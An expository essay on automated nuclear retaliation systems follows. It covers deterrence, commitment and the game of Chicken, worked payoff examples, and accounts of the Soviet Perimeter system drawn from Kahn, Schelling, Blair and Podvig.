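# Commitment races between opposing automated retaliation systems

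## Deterrence, commitment and the game of Chicken

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is useful before an attack, but a country would have to carry it out afterwards, when retaliating would not undo the damage and might provoke a second attack on the survivors. An attacker who foresees this may doubt that the country would retaliate. One proposed solution is an automated retaliation system, which consists of sensors, a decision rule and a link to weapons. Once someone has switched it on, it can launch a response without a further human decision, even if the country's leaders no longer want to retaliate. But rivals can build such systems too, and two opposing systems could fight a war that neither government would choose.

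In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, an American strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, explained why a president might not retaliate after an attack. A president whose anger abates long enough to think, he wrote, will see that nothing can undo the damage, and revenge may then look less sensible than making the best of a bad situation (reprinted in Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*). Kahn thought an enemy would still have some reason for fear, because even one who felt fairly sure that Americans would never rationally use their weapons had to reckon with their using them by accident, irresponsibly or in desperation. It is harder to say how much fear remains, and against which provocations.

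### Threats and what makes them believable

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), following the economist Thomas Schelling, define a threat as a rule for responding to the other side's action in a way that hurts both sides. Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an action, as when the United States told the Soviet Union that an attack on Western Europe would mean war between them. Compellence is a threat meant to force an action or its reversal. For example, President Kennedy put a naval quarantine around Cuba in October 1962. McDermott describes the quarantine as pressing the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from the island by raising the possibility that somebody would start shooting.

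Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, and *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the usual reasons. When a state gives in to a compellent threat, everyone can see it, which leaders hate. People also tend to fight harder to preserve the status quo than to change it, and a state that hands something over may be weaker in the next confrontation.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, for example by launching missiles from submarines hidden at sea. When two rivals both have this capability, each can destroy the other no matter who shoots first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this condition for much of the Cold War.

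A threat is credible if its target believes that the other side would probably carry it out. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would be fired for France. He very tentatively put the dividing line at the national border. A country can make others believe it will defend its homeland without much effort. When Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, for example, nobody supposed that he had first checked carefully that it was the right policy. Threats to fight abroad take more effort to make believable.

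Kahn's president is inside that border but still has reason to hesitate. The two writers are describing different moments. Fighting on the beaches can keep an invader out, whereas a retaliatory strike after the cities have been destroyed protects very little. The credibility problem therefore arises both after a devastating attack, when there may be nothing left to save, and in a quarrel over distant territory for which nobody would trade a capital city. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nuclear weapons do seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a homeland, and that scholars disagree about everything short of that. On the sceptical side they cite the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann, who concluded from statistics and case studies that nuclear blackmail fails because threats to launch for offensive purposes are hard to believe. The other camp answers with Schelling's idea of brinkmanship,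 in which a state raises the risk of a nuclear war that it would never deliberately start.

A threat also needs a red line, the act that will be punished. Kennedy drew one on television on 22 October 1962, when he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response". Schelling noticed that this contradicted the administration's policy of responding in proportion to the provocation. He still thought that simply affirming such a threat during a crisis must have made it somewhat more likely that one explosion would set off a full-scale war.

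### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. Game theorists use the name for any contest in which each side wants the other to yield and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. In a nuclear crisis, yielding means backing away from the disputed action or demand, and standing firm means pressing on until the threatened punishment follows. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, with side A's payoff first in each cell.

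| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If both yield, either could gain 1 point by standing firm, and if both stand firm, either could gain 99 points by yielding, so neither outcome is stable. The two stable outcomes are those in which one side stands firm and the other yields. In each, the side that yields would prefer the other stable outcome but cannot reach it alone, because standing firm against a firm opponent would lower its payoff from −1 to −100.

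The matrix does not show which of the two corners the players will reach, so each has to guess what the other will do. If A thinks B will stand firm with probability *q*, yielding gives A an average of −*q*, and standing firm gives (1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 1 − 101*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.01, so A should stand firm only if it thinks the probability that B will do so is below 1%. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each side stands firm at random 1% of the time. They then collide once in ten thousand plays, and each averages −0.01, slightly worse than if both had always yielded.

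That 1% shows that a very destructive threat may work even if the target barely believes it. Schwartz and Horowitz allow for this when they say that the target must believe the threat or at least see an unacceptably high risk in defying it. With these payoffs, a 2% risk is already unacceptable. But B can make the same calculation about A. If both are known to be sensible and to dislike collisions, each has reason to expect the other to swerve, and so has reason to drive straight on. Each player therefore wants to remove the doubt about its own choice while the other can still choose.

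### The driver without a steering wheel

In the standard illustration, which Collins uses in *Strategic moves and commitment*, driver A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. A can no longer yield, which removes the top row of the matrix. B now chooses between −1 and −100, and swerves. A has gained by giving up an option, which would make no sense in a decision that involved nobody else.

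This is a commitment, a step that makes it impossible or very damaging for an actor to depart later from an announced course of action. Writers on strategy usually credit the steering wheel example to Kahn, whose *On Escalation* (1965) described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". The New York Review of Books connected that phrase with Chicken in its review of the book. *On Escalation* also discusses the "rationality of irrationality", Kahn's name for tactics in which a player gains from irrational conduct or from the other side's expectation of it. The New Statesman includes throwing away the wheel among these tactics, along with feigned drunkenness.

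In a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggested that the winner of a contest over right of way may be the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against all contingencies. That driver no longer has a reason to avoid an accident, so the other must yield. This differs from throwing away the steering wheel in two ways that matter for machines. First, the insured driver can still turn but has no motive to, while a driver without a wheel cannot turn even if desperate to. Second, both drivers can throw away their wheels, but only one can use insurance this way because, as Schelling added, no company will insure the second driver once the first has cover.

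Generals have long known this principle. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that was counting on its retreat must reconsider. Schelling's modern example was Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, close to the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so if the Communists attacked, the troops would have to fight and the United States would probably have to help them. Such a move leaves the other side with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision.

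Schelling attached two conditions to his argument for commitment. He wrote that it would not even be crazy for the United States to arrange matters so that it had to carry out its threat, whether it wished to or not, provided that Soviet leaders understood what would follow and had control over themselves. In Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel while the other driver is looking at the radio gains nothing and can no longer steer. The same is true if the other car's brakes have failed.

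### The parts of an automated retaliation system

An automated retaliation system is an attempt to use military hardware to commit to retaliating, much as a driver in Chicken commits to not swerving by removing the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz define the nuclear version as a system that, once activated, lets a computer launch nuclear weapons without human approval. If a threat is a rule for how to respond to an opponent, such a system can execute that rule itself.

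The sensors, which may be seismometers, radiation detectors, radars or satellites, register physical traces of an attack, such as a tremor, a flash or a track on a screen. The decision rule uses those readings to determine whether someone has crossed the red line. It may be a few lines of fixed logic or a machine-learning program that infers patterns from training data, but it has to define the red line in terms of what the sensors can measure. Where a president might describe the red line as "an attack on our country", the rule would need a definition more like "at least three detonations within ten minutes at sites on this list" (an invented example), and the two descriptions will not always cover the same events. A false trigger occurs when the system launches although nobody crossed the red line.

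The weapon link carries a valid launch order to missiles or aircraft. Without it, the sensors and the rule could only warn of an attack. The activation switch matters just as much to the theory, because the commitment begins when somebody turns the system on. A state could leave its system off in peacetime and switch it on in a crisis, and until then its leaders would be as free to hesitate as leaders without such a system.

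The last feature is the override, which lets people stop the system after activation. Wohlstetter records that Kahn listed six desirable qualities in a deterrent, including that it be inexorable and controllable. An override makes the system more controllable but less inexorable. If a president can cancel retaliation with a telephone call, an attacker may hope for that call, but without an override nobody could stop the system from retaliating by mistake.

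### From human decision to full automation

Retaliation can be more or less automatic. At one end of the scale, the national leader decides after the attack and is fully free to do nothing. Schelling found this arrangement hard to make convincing, because the Soviets would expect the Americans to reconsider and find a way of giving them "one more chance".

Pre-delegation goes further by giving launch authority in advance to someone or something other than the national leader. During the 1964 American presidential campaign, some people wanted theatre commanders or even lower ranks to have authority over nuclear weapons. Schelling thought such proposals were partly a bargaining tactic, meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy. But an officer is still a person, and may be more cautious than the enemy feared or less cautious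 than the leader hoped.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling distinguished two ways in which a negotiator gains by sending an agent. The agent may have interests of his own, like an insurance company that goes to court to protect its reputation where a private motorist would settle. Or the agent may carry instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and the other party can see this. A bold commander is the first kind of agent and, like the insured driver, can turn but is less inclined to. A machine is closer to the second kind, and to the car with no steering wheel.

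Full automation is at the far end of the scale, with no human decision between the sensors and the launch. The Soviet Perimeter system was an intermediate design, which passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how automated a system really is. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word together. Schelling remarked that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles to launch at Washington at the time. He accepted that such displays can work on people, but thought that the United States should get something less idiosyncratic for 50 billion dollars a year of defence spending.

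A real automated retaliation system would make a state's threats more persuasive, but whether it would leave the state better off depends on what its rival has been building in the meantime. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and everyone knows it. When two people there bargain over a price face to face, the first to make an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. When they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and if the offers are incompatible there is no sale. If two states with automated retaliation systems make incompatible commitments in the same way, the result is the −100 outcome in the payoff matrix. Automation might solve the credibility problem, or it might turn it into a contest over who commits first.

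## How delegating retaliation to a machine makes a threat credible

A game with two moves shows why retaliation is in doubt. An attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to retaliate. If the attacker doesn't attack, both sides score 0. If it attacks and the defender doesn't retaliate, the attacker scores +5 and the defender −10. If the defender retaliates, the attacker scores −100 and the defender −110. These payoffs and the probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates.

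Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, working out the last move first. After an attack, the defender scores −10 by doing nothing and −110 by retaliating, so it does nothing. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because it scores +5 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Promising to retaliate doesn't change the payoffs, so the attacker can ignore the promise. The defender ends up with −10, when it could have had 0 by making sure that it would retaliate.

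Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, listed four ways to make a threat credible in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it will lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appear to be irrational. Delegating retaliation to a machine is a way of doing the first.

Schelling took an example of apparent irrationality from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks freely around London with nitroglycerin in his jacket. He can set it off by pressing a small ball in his pocket, and the police leave him alone because they believe he would. He says that only his character keeps him safe. If he instead had to keep pressing the ball to prevent the explosion, the police would not have to judge his character, because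 seizing him would loosen his grip. But he would also set off the explosion by accident if he tripped and let go.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn described the purest machine of this kind in *On Thermonuclear War*. *Air Force Magazine* later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that for perhaps 10 billion dollars, the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, and reliable communication lines would link it, through a computer, to hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

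In the two-move game, this machine takes away the defender's move. An attack would automatically leave the attacker with −100, so the attacker does not attack, and the defender scores 0. Kahn wrote that, barring such things as coding errors, the machine would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack.

Kahn then extended the idea to lesser provocations with the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would keep the computer supplied with information about world affairs and write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world. A third device, the Homicide Pact Machine, would destroy only the two countries at war. Kahn observed that practical men minded it less than the doomsday machine because their own equipment would not kill them, and he thought it dangerous because some people had stopped finding it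 bizarre. Of the three devices, it is the closest to an automated retaliation system that launches ordinary nuclear missiles.

According to the magazine's introduction, Kahn invented the machine to attack the view, orthodox by 1960, that any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total. He wanted leaders to have some option between surrender and the end of the world, and was not proposing that anyone build the machine.

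Wohlstetter lists six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first four. At 10 billion dollars, it would have cost a fifth of the figure Schelling gave a few years later for one year of American defence spending. Whether it is prone to accidents depends on the sensors and the code. It fails badly on control. Kahn objected that if deterrence broke down, the machine would kill too many people and nobody could step in to make a final decision. Giving the decision back to people would not rescue it, because Kahn doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals power of life and death over the whole world.

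Kahn thought most decision-makers, if forced to choose, would rather accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine. He had once been wary of discussing it because he feared a colonel might issue a formal requirement for one, but he wrote that this worry was unnecessary because everybody agreed the machine was unacceptable.

### How likely retaliation has to be

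Deterrence may need neither the certain retaliation nor the unlimited destruction of Kahn's machine. Suppose the defender's machine retaliates with probability *r*. An attack then gives the attacker an average of 5(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 5 − 105*r*. This is negative once *r* exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%, so the attacker would lose on average even if the machine failed nineteen times out of twenty.

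The threshold rises with the attacker's gain from an unanswered attack. If that gain is 50, the average is 50 − 150*r*, and *r* must exceed one third. In general, *r* must exceed (*G* − *S*)/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the attacker's gain from an unanswered attack, *L* its loss from an answered one, and *S* its payoff from not attacking.

| Attacker's position | *G* | *L* | *S* | Retaliation must be more likely than |
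|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain | 5 | 100 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Large gain | 50 | 100 | 0 | 33.3% |
| Small gain, ten times the punishment | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Small gain, but expects to lose 45 by waiting | 5 | 100 | −45 | 47.6% |

The last row describes a frightened attacker. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, Kahn reported that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed the Russians might strike if they felt they were pre-empting an American strike. He did not want the Russians to conclude "better a fearful end than an endless fear". A retaliation system that looks like preparation for a first strike could therefore raise the threshold it has to clear.

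Schelling had already moved the discussion from certainty to probability. American troops in Europe served as a trip wire, since a Soviet advance over them would draw the United States into the war. Schelling complained in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people assumed such a wire either worked or did not, when the probability of its working could lie anywhere in between. The book has a chapter on randomised threats, followed by one called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". The reasoning behind brinkmanship is that the threatener does not fully control what happens next, so it does not have to persuade anyone that it would choose the worst outcome.

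West Berlin was Schelling's best example. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and the 12,000 Allied troops there, 7,000 of them American, could not have defeated the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and do so in a way that guarantees the fighting cannot stop there. Nobody had specified what the United States would do afterwards, but it threatened to start a process that might quickly get out of hand.

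History News Network gives the example of two captives at the edge of a cliff. As soon as one gives in, both go free and the other gets a large prize. Neither can credibly threaten to drag both of them over, but a threat to take a 60% chance of falling might be credible. One captive can therefore win by dancing closer and closer to the edge, showing that he will accept a higher risk of slipping than the other will.

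A dancer near a cliff may fall while the other captive is still making up his mind to give in. A machine that retaliates with probability *r*, if it works properly, creates no risk of war until somebody attacks. In this respect it is more like the Berlin garrison, which was dangerous only to an army that tried to move it. The machine also does not need its owner to stay brave, whereas the dancer needs courage for each new step.

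More certain retaliation leaves the defender worse off if the attack comes anyway, perhaps because the attacker misjudged the odds. The defender then scores an average of −10 − 100*r*, which is −20 when *r* is 10% and −110 when retaliation is certain. Yet the 10% machine and the certain one are equally good at deterring an attacker who stands to gain 5 and knows the odds.

A defender would still want a margin, since it can only estimate the attacker's gain. Ellsberg noted that payoffs and risks are subjective, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic. But even a defender who believed that the gain might be as high as 50 would need only slightly more than a one-third chance of retaliation. Retaliation often does not have to be certain to deter. Kahn seems to have agreed, although he had conceived of a deterrent that would make retaliation as certain as possible.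 In Wohlstetter's extracts, he suggests that a small but certain punishment might deter criminals better, while a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better. The made-up payoffs fit his view of nations, since a certain penalty of 4 still leaves the attacker with a profit of 1, while a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation leaves it with an average loss of 0.25.

### A rule that an attacker cannot get round

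The argument works in practice only if the response follows automatically from the attack and nobody can easily cancel it. Governments have tried to arrange this without machines. Schelling found a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, to treat any order to stop as false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb. In April 1940 the Swiss army gave every soldier a similar instruction to treat any indication that Switzerland would not fight as enemy propaganda. Both texts seem to have been meant for discipline and morale, but they also make the response harder to cancel, because they discredit an order to surrender before anyone sends it.

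Such instructions still depend on people obeying them. Software removes that dependence, but the kind of software matters. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, noted that militaries have used rule-based systems in nuclear operations for decades. These systems are often reliable in predictable settings but perform poorly in novel ones. Machine-learning systems can learn in ways their designers did not intend, and an adversary can fool them with specially crafted data. Both flaws weaken a commitment, because the owner cannot say exactly what would trigger the response, and an attacker may hope to disguise an attack to avoid triggering it.

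The rule must also cover the right acts. In a 1960 magazine article, Kahn advised against using threats of annihilation to control anything short of an attack on one's own country. He argued that even a government that meant such a threat would not be believed, particularly if the challenge was at all ambiguous. A machine can remove doubt about whether the government will follow through, but it cannot resolve the ambiguity, because somebody has to write down in advance which acts count. Schelling made a related point about proportion. A tank on riot duty may fail to frighten a crowd, since nobody expects its crew to run people over or open fire, so armies protected their tanks with a mildly electric bumper. The bumper worked automatically, and the threat was credible because the shock was mild.

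If the definition of the trigger leaves a gap, an opponent will look for it. West Berlin was a clearly defined area with Western troops in it, and the Soviet Union did not cross its boundary. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was much vaguer. When the Berlin Wall went up, Schelling wrote, the West was able to interpret its obligation as not requiring force, and the Soviets had probably expected it to do so. Software applies its trigger as written, which rules out a lenient reading in a crisis but also leaves out any act its programmers forgot. *Credible Commitments* describes salami tactics, in which an opponent takes steps too small to activate the threatened response. The obvious way to use them against Kahn's machine, which is triggered by five bombs, is to drop four.

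The rival needs to know that the rule exists, but if it knows the exact trigger, it also knows how large an attack it can make without retaliation. One compromise is to announce the system but keep the trigger secret. Suppose an attacker thinks any trigger from one to ten bombs is equally likely. A single bomb then carries a 10% risk of retaliation, which is too high for a gain of 5. For a gain of 50, three bombs would still be worth the risk (30%), but four would not (40%). Secrecy therefore removes most of the room for attacks below the trigger, but it also keeps a rival who is trying to stay below the trigger from knowing where it is.

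### Showing a rival that the system is on

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling the world about it. A rogue American commander then sends a bomber without authorisation, and a single explosion from it triggers the machine, as Ellsberg recounts in a book extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. The machine works as designed but has deterred nobody, because it was still secret. The real Soviet Union also kept its Perimeter system secret.

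Even a government that wants its automated system to be seen will find software much harder to show than a physical object. Satellites can photograph missiles and command bunkers, but they cannot reveal whether a program is running or whether it can be stopped. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence, points out how opaque the programming of such systems is to outsiders.

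Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate or test its system, announce it publicly so that backing down would be embarrassing, or tell the target in private. A test would prove that the system can launch, but not that it is currently switched on or that the president has no secret code to cancel it. A statement proves even less, because a government whose system is off can make the same one. The rival also knows that a cautious government would ideally keep the system off while everyone believes it is on, since this gives full deterrence with no danger of an accident.

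Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows how much a little doubt about a commitment can weaken it. To illustrate this with the two-move game, let the defender switch on a machine that always retaliates, which lowers its payoff by 1 through money spent and accident risk. If the attacker can see the switch perfectly, it holds back, and even after losing the 1, the defender is much better off than with the −10 of an unanswered attack. Now suppose that the attacker's spies misread the switch 1% of the time, in either direction.

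A pattern in which the defender always switches the machine on cannot last. The attacker would be sure that it was on, so if the spies reported that it was off, the attacker would put this down to the 1% error and hold back anyway. A defender who knew that would leave the machine off to save its cost. The two sides can, however, settle into a pattern in which the machine is always off and the attacker always attacks. An attacker who is sure that the machine is off dismisses any report to the contrary. A defender who expects an attack whatever the spies report is better off without the machine, because it then loses 10 instead of 111. Bagwell proved a general version of this result for games where any signal could follow any action and the second player has a single best reply to each move. If neither player randomises, the only equilibria are those that the players would reach if the second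 could not see the first's move at all, so even slight noise removes the advantage of moving first.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this depends on ruling out randomised choices. If players may randomise, there is also an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, and it gets closer as the noise shrinks. In the example, the defender switches the machine on about 83% of the time. The attacker holds back whenever its spies report that the machine is on, and attacks about 11% of the time when they report that it is off. Attacks happen about 2% of the time, and the defender averages −1.1, barely worse than the −1 it would get if the spies never erred. If they erred only once in a thousand times, the defender would switch the machine on about 98% of the time.

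The bad equilibrium remains, and van Damme and Hurkens needed a further theory of how players choose between equilibria to argue that the good one would prevail. But their argument seems stronger than Bagwell's when the noise is slight. Bagwell's unravelling happens only if the attacker is so sure of its prior belief that no intelligence report could change its mind, and few attackers would be that sure about a machine that could kill them.

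Heavier noise is more worrying. With the same payoffs, if the spies misread the switch more than 7.5% of the time, the defender never gains by switching the machine on, however the attacker uses their reports. The defender would too often end up in a nuclear war with an attacker who thought the machine was off. An error rate of 7.5% does not sound high for spies reporting on a secret program inside a foreign command system. With a machine that retaliated only 10% of the time, a misreading would do the defender less harm, and the defender could still gain by switching it on with an error rate of up to 30%.

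### People still hold the switch

The political scientist Dan Reiter has called giving a computer the power to implement a commitment perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands. In a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, he wrote that this solves the problem "because a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". One objection is that people are troubled by such actions, and they have to build the system, switch it on and refrain from stopping it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this, writing that leaders may hate to give up personal control and that whether anyone believes a system is active will depend on the stakes, the country's technology and how much risk its leaders seem willing to take.

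Even if the machine only moves the credibility problem to an earlier date, the earlier date matters because the leader's incentives are different then. After an attack, the defender would lose another 100 points by retaliating and gain nothing. Before an attack, the defender loses 1 point by switching on the machine and may save 10. A selfish and sensible leader would switch it on if the chance of an attack were above 10%, so a rival has good reason to believe that this leader would. When an attack seems less likely than that, the leader would do better to leave the machine off. Such systems may therefore be most believable in a crisis and least believable against an attack without a preceding crisis.

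The override is harder to defend because it brings back the original game. A leader who survives the attack and has a working override again faces a choice between −10 and −110, and will use the override. But an automated system still launches by default, so the missiles are fired if the leader is dead, cut off or arguing with the generals when time runs out. Schwartz and Horowitz emphasise that other ways of raising the risk of nuclear war, such as putting missiles on high alert, still need somebody to order the launch. Automation is therefore most persuasive against an attacker who hopes to destroy the leadership. This fits the view of Horowitz and colleagues that automation will most attract states that fear losing their ability to retaliate. They add that states may also automate their launch procedures, or threaten to, for coercive advantage.

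Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the system exists, a 50% chance that it is switched on if it exists, a 50% chance that nobody would stop it in time, and an 80% chance that the sensors and missiles would work. Multiplied together, these give a 12% chance of retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that claiming to have activated such a system can add credibility even if the target only half believes it. In this example, a 12% risk is enough to deter an attacker who stands to gain 5, since that takes only 4.8%, but not one who stands to gain 50, since that takes more than a third.

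The machine's effect also depends on how credible the human threat it replaces already was. Backward induction puts the chance of human retaliation at zero, but no real attacker could be that sure an angry president would hold back. If the attacker already puts that chance at 10%, a gain of 5 would not tempt it even without a machine, and the extra 12% from a machine would not deter it from pursuing a gain of 50. The machine changes the outcome only when it raises the attacker's estimate from below the deterrence threshold to above it.

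## What the Soviet Perimeter system did and what it was for

The best-known real system for guaranteeing retaliation is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, widely known as Dead Hand. It came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. The Soviet government did not announce it, so it could hardly have changed an American president's estimate of how likely retaliation was. Its builders had the more basic worry that an American attack might leave nobody to give the order.

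### The fear of decapitation

A decapitating strike kills a country's leaders, or cuts them off from their forces, before they can respond. David Hoffman, who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear such a strike in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union had stationed its SS-20 missiles, and NATO was preparing to put American Pershing II missiles in Europe.

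In a conversation in Moscow in December 1992, summarised in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Vitalii Kataev explained why the Pershings were so alarming. Kataev, who had worked in the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. He added that if Warsaw Pact troops were about to capture the missiles in a war, NATO would have to fire them or lose them.

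The main interviewee that day was General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for their control systems. He said he had firmly believed, from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, that the United States was willing and able to strike first. Virtually all the Soviet interviewees in the study thought the Americans were preparing to do so, according to the summary on History News Network. These men were speaking after the Cold War and may have exaggerated how threatened they had felt, but a secret speech from 1981 supports their accounts. In it, the KGB chief Yuri Andropov made it his agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

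Soviet decision-making added to the danger. So few people could authorise a strike that an attack on them and on the central command post might have prevented any response, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of researcher Pavel Podvig's book on Russia's nuclear arsenal. Missiles that survived in their silos would have been useless without an order, so a second-strike capability also required a way to send the order after such an attack.

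### From activation to launch

Perimeter normally stayed off. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin replied that it was not on and that someone would turn it on only in a crisis. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson 2009), published in *Wired*, gave a similar account. Its main source was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had served in the Strategic Rocket Forces and on the General Staff.

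Activation gave a command post part of the power to launch. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and former missile launch officer, described the process in a 1993 newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. The General Staff held codes that prevented lower ranks from firing missiles on their own. To activate the system, it sent some of those codes to a special radio station, which could then operate without further instructions. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes a similar step, the "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order later. Podvig thinks leaders would normally issue the preliminary command only after the early-warning system had detected an attack.

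The command posts would then wait for a launch order from the centre while sensors checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and overpressure (the jump in air pressure caused by a blast), while Thompson listed seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Combining several kinds makes sense because an earthquake shakes the ground without producing a flash or radiation.

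If the sensors registered an explosion, the equipment would check whether the link to the General Staff still worked. If it did, the General Staff kept the decision. If the link was dead, according to Thompson, launch authority passed immediately to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. Podvig's book says launching without the leader required all three of these conditions: advance authorisation, recorded nuclear explosions and a lost connection.

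The last stage was to get the order to the weapons after an attack had destroyed the ordinary communications. Perimeter did this with command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes. Missiles in silos would receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews. According to Korobushin, the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for the silos of ordinary missiles.

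Blair reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent the activation message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket, a converted SS-20, flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to them. One of the SS-18s then launched from its silo towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

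American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. It showed that an order could reach a missile thousands of kilometres away without help from the missile's crew. Blair does not report whether or how the exercise simulated nuclear explosions or a lost connection. The test is therefore good evidence that the relay worked, but weak evidence about who or what would have decided to launch.

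### How automatic it was

Witnesses and researchers disagree about that decision.

| Account | What happens once the conditions are met | Who still has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin in 1992, as recorded by Hines and colleagues | Sensors trigger the command rockets | Nobody |
| Blair in 1993 | An automated station forms and sends the launch order | A small team, for "certain mechanical procedures" |
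| Podvig's book | A central or reserve command post may order a launch | The people at that post |
| Thompson in 2009 | Launch authority passes to a bunker | Whoever is on duty there |

Korobushin's remark that nobody needed to push a button might have referred to the missile silos, which fire without their crews in every account. But he also claimed that the system would work even if every nuclear command centre had been destroyed, which rules out a role for an officer in a bunker. He was in a position to know, but the published record is a summary that Mishulovich prepared from notes on a conversation of about an hour, so it may omit some qualifications Korobushin made.

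Blair wrote in 1993 that thousands of warheads could be launched "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. But his article also describes a small team at the radio station who carried out mechanical procedures. If they could refuse, the system was only semi-automatic, and Blair does not make clear whether they could. Hoffman's later account is clearer, because it says that officers in the bunker had to decide whether to launch.

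Several of the later accounts depend on the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Podvig's book acknowledges that almost no information about the command system was available and that it drew on Blair and Yarynich. Yarynich was also Thompson's main source.

Better evidence comes from an internal Central Committee document of 1985. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department for military industry, complained that too little attention had been given to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system that the top leadership would switch on during a crisis. He was writing for colleagues, with no foreign audience to reassure, and would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter already worked this way. Podvig concludes from the document that the Soviet Union did not operate Perimeter in automatic mode at the time.

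However, Soviet designers had considered an automatic version. Hoffman says the Soviet Union rejected a fully automatic system, which he calls Dead Hand, in favour of Perimeter. In the plan described in Podvig's book, the supreme commander would activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set period. The commander could cancel the launch if he learned that the warning was false, but retaliation would go ahead if he was killed before he could do so.

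This override had a deadline, and the system would launch if no cancellation arrived in time. Its weakness was that a leader might be alive and want to cancel but have no working line. According to Podvig's book, the decision to deploy Perimeter took into account the possibility that nobody would be able to stop the automatic sequence. With an officer in the bunker, silence from Moscow was no longer enough to trigger a launch. The Soviet Union thus chose pre-delegation to a person over full automation.

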